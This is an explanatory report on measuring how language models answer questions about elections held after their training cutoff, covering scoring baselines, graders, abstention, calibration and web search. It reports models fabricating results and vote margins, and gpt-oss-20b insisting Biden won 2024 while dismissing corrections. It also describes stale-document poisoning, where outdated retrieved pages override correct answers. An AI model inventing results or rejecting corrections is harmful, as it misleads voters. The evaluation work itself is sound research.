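The Crystal Ball ratings were wrong on four seats, all of which flipped. They were right on every held seat, so the formula divides by zero there. No score on the held seats could show that a model knew more than the forecasters did on the eve of the vote.

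The formula assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses at the baseline success rate. A model that has read polls does better than a coin toss without knowing any result, so the coin-toss correction overstates its knowledge. The formula also assumes the model answers every question. If it declines the questions it would have guessed on, correcting the remaining answers for guessing removes credit it earned.

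Guesses about one election night are not independent. A model that predicts a Democratic wave and names the Democrat in every race gets all 15 flipped seats right and all the held ones wrong. With the coin-toss baseline, its k is 100% on the flipped seats and −100% on the held seats. A tester should report both figures, because the flipped seats alone would credit the model with perfect knowledge.

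Small samples add to the problem, because dividing by 1 − g increases the margin of error as well as the score. With 15 seats and g at 50%, the margin doubles from 25 points to 50. When the Crystal Ball ratings are the baseline, only four flipped seats separate it from a perfect score, so each one moves k by 25 points.

A test report should give at least three baselines:

- Incumbent: the score from naming whoever holds the office. It needs no data on the campaign.
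- Poll favourite: the score from naming the leader in the polls or in a forecaster's ratings.
- Market price: the score from naming the favourite on a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that typically pay a dollar if a candidate wins. A price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%.

As with the forecasters' ratings, polls and betting prices should come from around the model's cutoff date. Figures from the eve of the vote are a stricter standard, and they matter most when the cutoff is uncertain. Prices are available for any day on which a contract traded, but few people bet on state House races, and prices in thinly traded markets are unreliable.

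A tester can also measure guessing directly by giving the questions to a model whose training certainly ended before the vote. A weak model gives too low a baseline for a strong one, since offline accuracy on LiveNewsBench's questions ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to 21.5% for GPT-5.2.

### True-or-false claims and open questions

An open question such as "Who won?" leaves more room for error than a claim the model only has to accept or reject. Two fact-checking studies show that scores on such claims are hard to interpret.

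*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains about 6,000 claims, many from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and lets models answer true, false or unknown. GPT-4o's Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for chance, fell from 0.405 on claims from before 2024 to −0.022 on claims from 2025. The model's share of "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%, but it still gave a verdict on 71% of the 2025 claims, and those verdicts were no better than chance.

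Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found the opposite pattern with 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of claims from before its October 2023 cutoff and 80.5% of those from after it. They suspect that models judge claims partly by their wording, such as how formal or detailed it is, and do not take the higher score as evidence that GPT-4o knew about later events. They also note that a claim published after the cutoff can concern an earlier event, and that the developer may have added newer data.

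Fact-checkers mostly write about claims they find false, so a model that tends to answer "false" can score well on accuracy without knowing anything. The Matthews correlation gives such a model a score near zero, which may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The 2025 accuracy figures also leave out claims on which a model gave no verdict. GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the claims it judged but gave no verdict on 43%, so it was right about only 42% of all claims.

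Unlike an open question, "Sherrod Brown won the Ohio special Senate election: true or false?" names a candidate and gives a guessing model an even chance of being right. If a tester needs the true-or-false format, each true claim should have a false partner, here "Jon Husted won the Ohio special Senate election", asked in a separate conversation. If a race counts as right only when the model judges both claims correctly, random guessing scores 25% on average and a model that always answers "true" scores zero.

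### Separating abstentions from policy refusals

SimpleQA's "not attempted" grade is too broad for a test about elections. *Cortex* (2026) prints a shortened version of the grading instructions, which gives the same label to a model that doesn't know, a model that refuses and a model that is too vague. Most of the models in GDELT's test would have received that grade because their safeguards blocked the question, so their responses don't show whether they could recognise a gap in their knowledge.

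An election test needs separate labels for abstentions, policy refusals and vague replies. "My training data ends before that election" is an abstention, while "I can't discuss elections" is a policy refusal. "I can't help with that" is a vague reply that could be either, and the control questions can help show which.

The labels can change the results considerably. Suppose 60 of Model B's 80 declined questions were policy refusals. Its accuracy is 15% if the tester includes them in the total and 37.5% if the tester drops them. Dropping them assumes the model would have been as accurate on those questions as on the rest. Nobody can check this from the responses, so a report should give both figures.

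### Does the model decline the right questions?

A cautious model is useful only if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Refusal Index, where "refusal" means any response that declines to answer, whatever the reason.

The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 if there is no relationship. A single response isn't enough to measure these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues let the model decline questions in a first pass, then make it answer those questions in a second. They count the questions by whether the model declined them and whether its answers were wrong. They then find the correlation that best fits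 those counts, assuming that both tendencies follow a joint bell curve.

Suppose Model B has to answer its 80 declined questions and gets 15 right.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 15 | 5 |
| Declined, then answered in the second pass | 15 | 65 |

Model B was right on 75% of the questions it chose to answer and 19% of those it declined, which gives an index of about 0.73. If it had also got 75% of the declined questions right, the index would be 0. Model A has no index because it never declined a question.

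Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. To see how far caution alone affects the scores, they gave five of the models four sets of instructions that encouraged declining to different degrees. The index varied by 9% of its average value, compared with 22% for the F-score, 31% for accuracy and 47% for a score with a penalty of 0.2, so it is harder to improve simply by telling a model to be careful. For one small model, Gemma 3 12B, the index varied by 23%. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index between models. Claude models and most Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, and the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models did worse.

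The index needs a mix of known and unknown questions. A model with a June cutoff would know almost none of the midterm results, so a test on those alone would show little about whether it answers when it knows and declines when it doesn't. Combining the 30 winner questions with the 30 controls solves this, since the model should answer the controls and decline the new results. Policy refusals cause a different problem, because a model barred from the subject by its developer may decline in the second pass too.

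### Checking an automated grader

For 100 questions and one or two models, a person can read every response. Many models and repeated runs require an automated grader, usually another language model, which also makes mistakes.

Wei and colleagues read 100 responses from each of SimpleQA's three grades and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300. In another check, they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers as wrong. On manual review, 15 of the 56 were right. The grader was reliable overall, but more than a quarter of its "incorrect" grades in that check were mistakes. Another 28 of the 56 revealed faults in the questions or reference answers, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's own error rate at around 3%.

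Post-cutoff questions have the reverse problem, because most answers are wrong. If a model's true accuracy is 5% and the grader accepts 3% of wrong answers, the measured accuracy is almost 8%. The check should therefore cover every answer the grader marked as correct, since these are few enough to read in full, and a sample of the rest.

The grading instructions also need adapting to elections. SimpleQA's grading prompt, which Zhang and colleagues reused for LiveNewsBench, requires a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, but one of its examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. A grader that followed the example could accept a wrong vote margin, so the instructions should include the tolerance for each margin question. The prompt also accepts misspelled names, and missing surnames when the full name is obvious. For Alaska's two Dan Sullivans, the answer key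 has to specify whether the name alone is enough.

Before the tester relies on the grader, two people should mark a sample of responses without seeing its grades. The sample should include extra stale answers, hedged guesses and policy refusals. Comparing the two people's marks shows how much disagreement comes from unclear rules. If they cannot agree on whether "Husted, as of my last update" is a wrong answer or an abstention, the tester should settle the rule before rerunning the grader.

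## What do models say about an election they never saw, and how sure are they?

Two models with the same score on the midterm questions can still mislead people in different ways. One might name the previous office-holder, while the other might make up a vote count and repeat it when a user objects. A tester can learn more than the score shows by sorting the wrong answers by type and asking how confident the model is in each.

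### Five kinds of answer

The table shows how a model with a June 2026 cutoff might reply to "Who won the special US Senate election of 3 November 2026 in Ohio?"

| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Abstention | My training data ends before that election, so I don't know |
| Stale answer | JD Vance, who won the seat in 2022 |
| Plausible guess | Sherrod Brown won |
| Invented detail | Jon Husted won by 51.2% to 46.9% |
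| Refusal to accept a correction | When the user reports that Brown won: That is incorrect, Husted won |

The answer "Jon Husted" with no further detail fits two of these rows, because the model may be naming the incumbent, which is stale, or guessing that he won. The two are easier to tell apart when the incumbent retired. In Kentucky, "Mitch McConnell" is a stale answer because he was not on the ballot, while "Andy Barr" is at least a good guess.

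Invented details are the easiest to recognise. A model might name Brown as the winner based on the polls, but no text written by June could include the final margin, so any exact figure it gives is made up.

Testing for the last kind takes a second message. A model without the results cannot check a user's report of them, so it should respond to "Brown won" and "Husted won" the same way, by saying that it cannot confirm the claim and continuing on that basis. The tester should try both. A third message should contradict a result in the model's training data, for example by claiming that Tim Ryan beat Vance in 2022. A model that accepts this too is agreeing with whatever the user writes.

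### A model that kept electing Joe Biden

The best-known case involves gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Soon after the release, a user gave it a riddle about two US presidents who have the same parents. The usual answer is Grover Cleveland, who counts as both the 22nd and the 24th president, but Donald Trump has also been a correct answer since January 2025.

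The model correctly identified the last election in its training data. When the user pressed it about 2024, it answered that Joe Biden had won. When the user objected, it dismissed the objections as false and recommended proper research with legitimate sources. Late in the conversation it said that its training data ended before the election and that it did not know the result, but it still maintained that Biden had won.

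The user's correction was partly wrong, which may have made things worse. The user wrote that Biden had not run, but he ran, won enough delegates for the nomination and withdrew on 21 July 2024. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for the gpt-oss models, so everything in the model's training data on the subject contradicted the user. A correction that gave only the election result would have been a fairer test.

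The larger gpt-oss-120b reportedly did not make the same claim. But single conversations are weak evidence that two models differ, because a model can answer differently on another attempt. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the two models declined questions about recent news at similar rates, 28% for the smaller and 32% for the larger.

### An encyclopedia entry with no winner

Models can also write at length about an election whose result they don't know, without stating a result. LLMpedia is an online encyclopedia that language models write from their weights, without search. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the entry *United States presidential election, 2024*, which lists Biden and Trump as the nominees. This suggests that the model's knowledge stops before Biden's withdrawal.

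The section on results describes, in the past tense, certified vote totals in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, recounts in some places, lawsuits and an "incoming administration", but never names a winner. Most of this would fit any close US election. A grader using SimpleQA's rules would mark the entry "not attempted" on the question of who won. Yet the entry includes no warning that the model has no information about the outcome.

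Other details are stale or invented. The entry lists Kevin McCarthy among the congressional leaders who responded to the result, but he lost the speakership in October 2023 and left Congress that December. It also lists the Commission on Presidential Debates as the organiser of debates in Atlanta and Las Vegas. The commission ran the debates in earlier elections, but CNN and ABC held the 2024 presidential debates, in Atlanta and Philadelphia. Checking only the winner would miss these errors.

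### How often do models decline?

For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues also recorded how often each model declined to answer, using a language model to detect refusals and evasive replies. GPT-4o declined 99% of questions after the last drop in its accuracy. Grok-4 declined 6.5% before its drop and 77% after it. The table adds three models for which the paper gives average scores after the drop. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming that a declined question scores zero.

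| Model | Declined before last drop | Declined after | Average score after (out of 2) | Marks earned on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 95% | 0.05 | About 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 0.19 | 14% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 13% | 0.14 | 8% |

Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-120b have higher average scores than Claude Sonnet 4 after the drop because they attempt far more questions, though most of their attempts are wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 attempts about one question in twenty and earns around half the marks on those, so it seems to answer mainly when it has some basis for an answer. It also declined the most questions of the three on older news, including 29% even for the period where it did best.

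These rates probably overstate how often the same models would decline to answer in ordinary use, because LLMLagBench's prompt invites the reply "I don't know", which few chatbot users do. For gpt-oss-120b, the detected drop comes well before the declared cutoff of June 2024, so the period "after" the drop includes events partly covered in its training data. Its rate on events after June 2024 could be higher than 32%.

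Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models decline less often and so are more likely to invent answers about recent events. The two Gemma 3 models fit this pattern, with the larger declining 46% of the time and the smaller 13%. But among other small models, GPT-4o mini declined 96% of questions after its last drop, Claude 3 Haiku 97% and Ministral 8B 92%. Ministral 8B declined 80% of all the questions, old and new, so its high rate shows general reluctance more than awareness of its cutoff. Developers' choices in later training seem to matter more than size.

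Mistral's Small 3.2 declined nearly every question about 2025 and answered the other 15 wrongly. A Polish team trained the same model further, and their version earned full or partial marks on about 19% of its post-cutoff questions. Pęzik and colleagues attribute the difference to the original model's stronger training to follow instructions.

Newer models differ just as much on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. When a model doesn't give the right answer, the test measures how often it gives a wrong one instead of declining. Reported rates for 2026 models are 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The test is not specifically about events after the cutoff.

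A high refusal rate doesn't always reflect well-judged caution, because some refusals may result from developers' policies. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models what share of voters viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favourably before the 2024 election. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable percentages for either candidate. Some of the excluded models replied that they could not provide accurate election predictions, and the paper suggests that their developers had deliberately restricted the subject. Claude 3 Haiku gave usable figures for Trump but not for Harris, which neither simple ignorance nor a uniform ban on election questions explains. The study also excluded replies in the wrong format, so the cause could be an unexpected answer category.

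### Why a model answers when it cannot know

One likely cause is the training text, because articles from before a vote treat the contest as open or favour one side. By June 2024, gpt-oss-20b's training text would have included months of articles about Biden's campaign and years of articles stating that he beat Trump in 2020, many of them rebutting claims that he had not. The phrase "Biden won" would have been common in that text, and the model may have applied it to the 2024 election.

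Models that rely on the same expectations should make the same mistakes. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found signs of this when they asked six models for the probability of a "yes" on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.42 on questions settled by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on those settled from the end of June 2025. Among the four Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li, Li and Cong attribute the rise to models hedging in the same way on events they have not seen. Models from one company also share much of their training, so the Claude figures are weaker evidence than the overall rise.

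A model that isn't told today's date may also assume that little time has passed since its training cutoff. This would explain replies that an election "has not taken place yet", and it fits complaints from users in 2025 that chatbots described President Trump's new executive orders as hypothetical, even after fetching them from the White House website. It does not explain the Biden case or the encyclopedia entry, where the models treated the election as over. Asking the same questions with and without the true date would show how many errors come from this assumption. If a model that replied "not yet held" starts to invent winners once it has the date, then supplying the date is not enough to correct its answers.

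Training is another factor. Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards bluffing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) looked for the effects in *AbstentionBench*, which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of many kinds, drawn from 20 datasets. Their main measure was the share of these questions on which a model did not give a definite answer, including when it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what made the question unanswerable.

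Their category closest to elections is "stale" questions, which are FreshQA questions whose correct answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the tested models. On these questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at abstaining, probably because they had learned the outdated answer more often.

AbstentionBench's stale questions are harder than a set of questions about the midterms. "Who is the senator from Ohio?" gives no sign that the model's answer is out of date, whereas "Who won the election of 3 November 2026?" contains a date that the model can compare with its own cutoff. A model that fails on the stale questions may therefore still correctly decline to answer dated ones. The measurements are also rough, because the language model that judged whether a reply counted as holding back was right on only 88% of a hand-checked sample.

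The same study has better evidence about training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. The models with extra training held back 24% less on average, and they held back less even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved their accuracy. The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer.

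Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of later training. Each stage starts from the previous copy, so comparing them is closer to a controlled experiment than comparing different companies' models. Training on example answers and human preferences generally made the model better at declining to answer when it should, except when a question lacked necessary context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it worse at this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a clear reward for correct answers weakens a model's handling of questions that have no correct answer. Model size made almost no difference. Telling models when not to answer helped, so a tester should report the instructions along with the rates.

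In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about facts at particular times, using TimeQA, a dataset that supplies a passage of text with each question. Training only on example answers made the models overconfident. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded "No Answer" on unanswerable questions raised the share of these that a model recognised by 20% over training on examples alone, though similar risks of overconfidence remained.

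The reward they used still encourages some guessing. "No Answer" earns 1 point when it is right, while an exact answer earns 2, one point for matching and one for overlapping wording. Everything else in the choice between answering and declining earns roughly nothing. Suppose a model would be exactly right whenever the question has an answer, and puts the probability of that at q. Answering is worth 2q on average and declining is worth 1 − q, so answering pays when

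2q > 1 − q

which means whenever q is above one third. A developer who wants a model to stay silent at 50% confidence would have to raise the reward for declining.

### What happens inside a model before it answers

A further question is whether a model that makes up an answer contains any signal that it should have declined. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, at the moment before each produced the first word of its reply. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Nguyen and colleagues separated the words that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from all the others, and defined a margin:

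margin = highest score of any answering word − highest score of any abstaining word

A positive margin means that the model is more inclined to answer than abstain. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. For example, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no known answer. Probability grows exponentially with score, so the model's most likely answering word was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining word (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

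The margins partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was compared, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues then traced the margin to the parts of each model that produced it. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds something to the final scores. The team gave each component an adjustable setting and searched for the settings that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. The components that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those the search kept switched on or off despite steady pressure in the opposite direction.

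The components that favour answering act mostly in the earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the lean towards answering that has already built up. Multiplying the output of the abstaining components, even by 1,000, left the number of wrongly answered questions largely unchanged. A small program that read the same components and made its own decision was right 12 points more often than the margin, so the components held information that the model did not fully use.

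This finding fits the gpt-oss-20b conversation, in which the model wrote that it did not know the result but still defended an answer. It doesn't show that the same mechanism was at work, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-20b, and their questions were about unsettled matters or passages that lacked the needed information, not news from after a training cutoff. The finding also doesn't explain why the early components favour answering, so it is compatible with the argument about training rewards but doesn't confirm it.

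### Measuring confidence

A fluent wrong answer doesn't show how likely the model considered it to be right. The usual method is to ask for a probability and compare many of them with the outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. If a model gives a 70% chance that Sherrod Brown won in Ohio, and he did, it scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A model that gives him a 5% chance scores 0.90. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

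Another fair comparison is someone who knows how often the answer is "yes" but nothing about individual questions. If 40% of the answers are "yes", stating 40% every time scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A forecaster who can't beat that score has added no information beyond the base rate.

Expected calibration error measures something narrower. Group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

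ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here b is a group and n_b is the number of answers in it. Suppose a model answers the 30 winner questions. It claims 90% confidence on 10 of them and gets 6 right, then claims 60% on the other 20 and gets 12 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 30 points and zero, so the error is (10/30) × 0.3 = 0.10, or 10 points. A low error alone doesn't show much skill, because the person who states 40% every time has an error of zero even though that confidence doesn't distinguish one race from another.

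### KalshiBench: a test that confuses two kinds of confidence

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) applied both measures to five models using KalshiBench, a set of yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The test used 300 questions settled in October and November 2025, after the cutoffs Nel lists for the models. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and then rated its confidence that the answer was "yes" from 0 to 100.

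Nel reports that all five models were badly overconfident and that only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against the base rate's 0.241. GPT-5.2, running with extended reasoning, did worst, and Nel takes this as a sign that longer reasoning harms calibration.

The results on elections are weak. Only 5 of the 24 election questions had the answer "yes", probably because a market often lists several candidates for one office, so always answering "no" would score 79%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model overall, answered 18 correctly, or 75%. That is one fewer than always answering "no", a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. Its Brier score on these questions was 0.172, slightly worse than the 0.165 from forecasting the base rate for every question. Nel nonetheless counts elections among the subjects on which models do well.

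A more serious problem is that Nel's calibration results are inconsistent. When the models were more than 90% confident, one table shows DeepSeek-V3.2 with the lowest error rate of all five, 14.7%. Another shows it with the lowest accuracy, 30.8%, which would mean it was wrong 69% of the time.

Both can be true if the tables measure different things, and Nel's counts suggest they do. A model that follows the instructions should give a figure below 50 whenever it answers "no". The table compares how often each model answered "no" with how often it gave a figure below 50.

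| Model | Answered "no" | Gave a figure below 50 | Brier score | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 81.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 80.1% | 65.3% |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50 only once, so it must have been reporting confidence in its own answer rather than the probability of "yes". If it correctly answered "no" and gave 95, its Brier score would be 0.90, because the figure is treated as a 95% chance of "yes". The forecast it intended would have scored 0.0025. Three of the other models seem to have done the same on many questions. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction to give the probability of "yes", and was the only model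 to beat the base rate.

The average confidence column avoids the confusion. Treating a 5 as 95% confidence in "no" reproduces its figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 from Nel's counts, so a model gets the same number whichever way it understood the question. Every model is still overconfident, but its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by only 4.5 to 16 points, compared with reported calibration errors of 12 to 40. Answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Nel's claims that longer reasoning damages calibration and that four of the five models are worse than the base rate may still be true, but this experiment can't support them.

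### Three thousand markets

Li, Li and Cong's September 2026 study has ten times as many questions and asks only for one probability, which leaves less room for this mistake. The four Claude models it tested had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 on the later questions, a real but small advantage over the base rate's 0.216. The larger of two Qwen models matched the base rate, and the smaller was worse. Newer or more expensive Claude models did no better than older or cheaper ones, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

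To see where the errors come from, Li, Li and Cong split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the questions split between "yes" and "no". The results for Claude Opus were:

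| Part | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (error) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Calibration improved after the cutoff, but the forecasts became vaguer. These changes roughly cancel out in the Brier score, which fell mainly because the later questions had more lopsided answers. The uncertainty ranges for the two reliability figures overlap, so the improvement in calibration is not firmly established.

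Reliability is a squared measure, so a figure of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 points. Nel reports a calibration error of 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, at least for the one model in KalshiBench that mostly followed the instructions.

Li, Li and Cong count every market settled from 30 June 2025 as post-cutoff, but they list a cutoff of July 2025 for Sonnet 4.5, August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Only 664 of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 supposedly post-cutoff questions were settled after its cutoff, and the other 42% were settled in a period that its training text could have covered. Opus 4.6 is barely affected, with 51 of about 1,500 questions settled before its cutoff, and Opus 4.1 is not affected, so the table above should still hold.

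Both studies asked the models for numbers and did not let them decline to answer. A model that gives a cautious 60% when asked for a probability may name a winner without hedging when asked who won. One reply is therefore not enough to judge its confidence, and the tester should put the midterm questions to each model in both forms. To avoid KalshiBench's confusion, the tester should ask in separate conversations for the probability that Brown won and the probability that Husted won. The two should add up to almost 100%. If they add up to 150%, the model's answers are not useful as probabilities.

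Judging calibration, like judging accuracy, requires results from many separate election dates. Suppose a model gives the Democrat a 60% chance in each of 30 races held on the same day, and the races are so closely linked that the Democrats win all of them or none. Even if 60% is exactly right, the measured calibration error will be 40 points if they win and 60 if they lose.

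## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search corrects most wrong answers about recent news. How many errors remain depends on the search system, the pages it returns and how the model weighs them against its training.

### The same questions with and without search

Zhang and colleagues tested models on the 200 human-reviewed LiveNewsBench questions with search on and off. For the search runs, they built one framework that lets every model query the search service Tavily, open pages from the results, or answer at each step. Each query returns ten results with a title, an address and a short extract. The usual limit is five searches and five opened pages per question.

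| Model | No search | Search, shared framework | Developer's own search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5% | 49.5% | Not tested |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0% | 27.0% | Not tested |

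Search raised accuracy for every model, by 17 to 74.5 points. Offline scores are a poor guide to scores with search. Qwen3 8B was the worst model offline but scored more than 20 points higher than gpt-oss-120b once both could search.

Some of the weak results come from trouble using the search tool. A model has to request a search in an exact format, and Kimi K2 Thinking got the format wrong on 44% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Format errors explain gpt-oss-120b's score less easily, because it averaged 2.7 searches and 1.6 opened pages per question, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but got only 27% right.

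The search limit matters too.

| Model | 1 search | 3 searches | 5 searches | 7 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 48.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.5% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.5% | 72.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.5% | 70.0% | 60.5% | 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.0% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 29.5% |

Every model did better with seven searches than with one, but scores did not rise steadily in between, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger search budget consistently helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 15 points when the limit rose from five to seven. That drop is too large to attribute to chance on 200 questions, and the paper doesn't explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 with five searches but lower with seven, so a test that reports results for only one limit could rank either model first.

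With one search allowed, gpt-oss-120b scored 6%, compared with 10% without search. Open models often ignored the one-search limit, and the framework counted the resulting output as a failed answer.

The gap was widest when the models used their developers' own search services. GPT-5.2 gained 16 points with OpenAI's service, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 42 with Anthropic's. The comparison isn't controlled, because Zhang and colleagues could not set the search limits of either service or see how it worked. They suggest that the prompts, the limits, the underlying search engine or the model's familiarity with the tools could explain the difference. Reports of search-enabled scores should therefore name the search service, the search limit and the date as well as the model.

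Most LiveNewsBench questions take several searches, so they are harder than a basic election question such as "Who won the special US Senate election of 3 November 2026 in Ohio?", which should take one. The benchmark is easier in another way, because it excludes questions whose answers change over time. Its models therefore rarely had to choose between an old fact and a new one, as they must when asked who holds an office.

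### Where a searched answer can go wrong

To answer from the web, a model has to search, find a current page and follow it. Suppose a model searches for 92% of questions, as Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test on midterm prompts. Suppose also that it finds a current page 95% of the time and follows that page 97% of the time. If these rates are independent, all three steps succeed in

0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 85%

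of cases. The other 15% can still include some right answers, from memory or luck. Each step looks reliable separately, so a tester who records only the final answer can't tell which one to blame.

### The model does not search

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested six models with search switched on. Some responses about voting rules had no citations, which the audit takes as a likely sign that the model had not searched. Only a third of those responses were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of all English responses and 55% of all Spanish ones. Fewer than one in ten Spanish responses without citations were complete.

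The language of the question seems to affect whether a model searches. When prompts contained a false or misleading claim, about 3% of English responses had no sources, compared with one in six Spanish responses.

A model's assumptions about the date may also matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 responses that ISD collected in June 2026. A model that makes this mistake may be less likely to search for the results of a vote in November 2026. Similarly, an undated question such as "Who is the junior senator from Ohio?" is riskier than a dated one because the model may already have an answer and not search to check it.

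### Search returns old pages

Old pages stay online after the facts change. ISD asked how an Arizona voter can fix a mail ballot when officials cannot verify the signature. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a deadline of five business days after the election, but a newer law had changed it to five calendar days for 2026. All the models did fairly badly on Arizona, and de la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that up-to-date information was hard to find.

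Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document misleads a model that already knows the right answer. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. They first asked each question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with an outdated document and checked whether the answer became wrong.

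Even when the document had a neutral label and the models were not told to trust it, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 30% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised the rates to 66% and 75%. These four figures are from samples of only 51 to 53 questions, but the effect also appeared in larger models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without help, but switched to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions after reading one outdated document. When given a current document, models followed it 97% to 100% of the time. They used the documents they were given, but did not reliably detect when one was out of date.

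The team then kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. In 50 cases, the old recommendation still held on one date and no longer held on the other. The measure is

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of trials in which the model gives the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time has a G of 1, and one that ignores the date has a G of 0. Dates alone changed the answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the limit appeared in a sentence or a table.

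For elections, this suggests that a publication date is weak protection against outdated information. An October 2026 article about "Senator Jon Husted" usually doesn't include the date his term ends. The model needs a page stating that it ends on 15 December.

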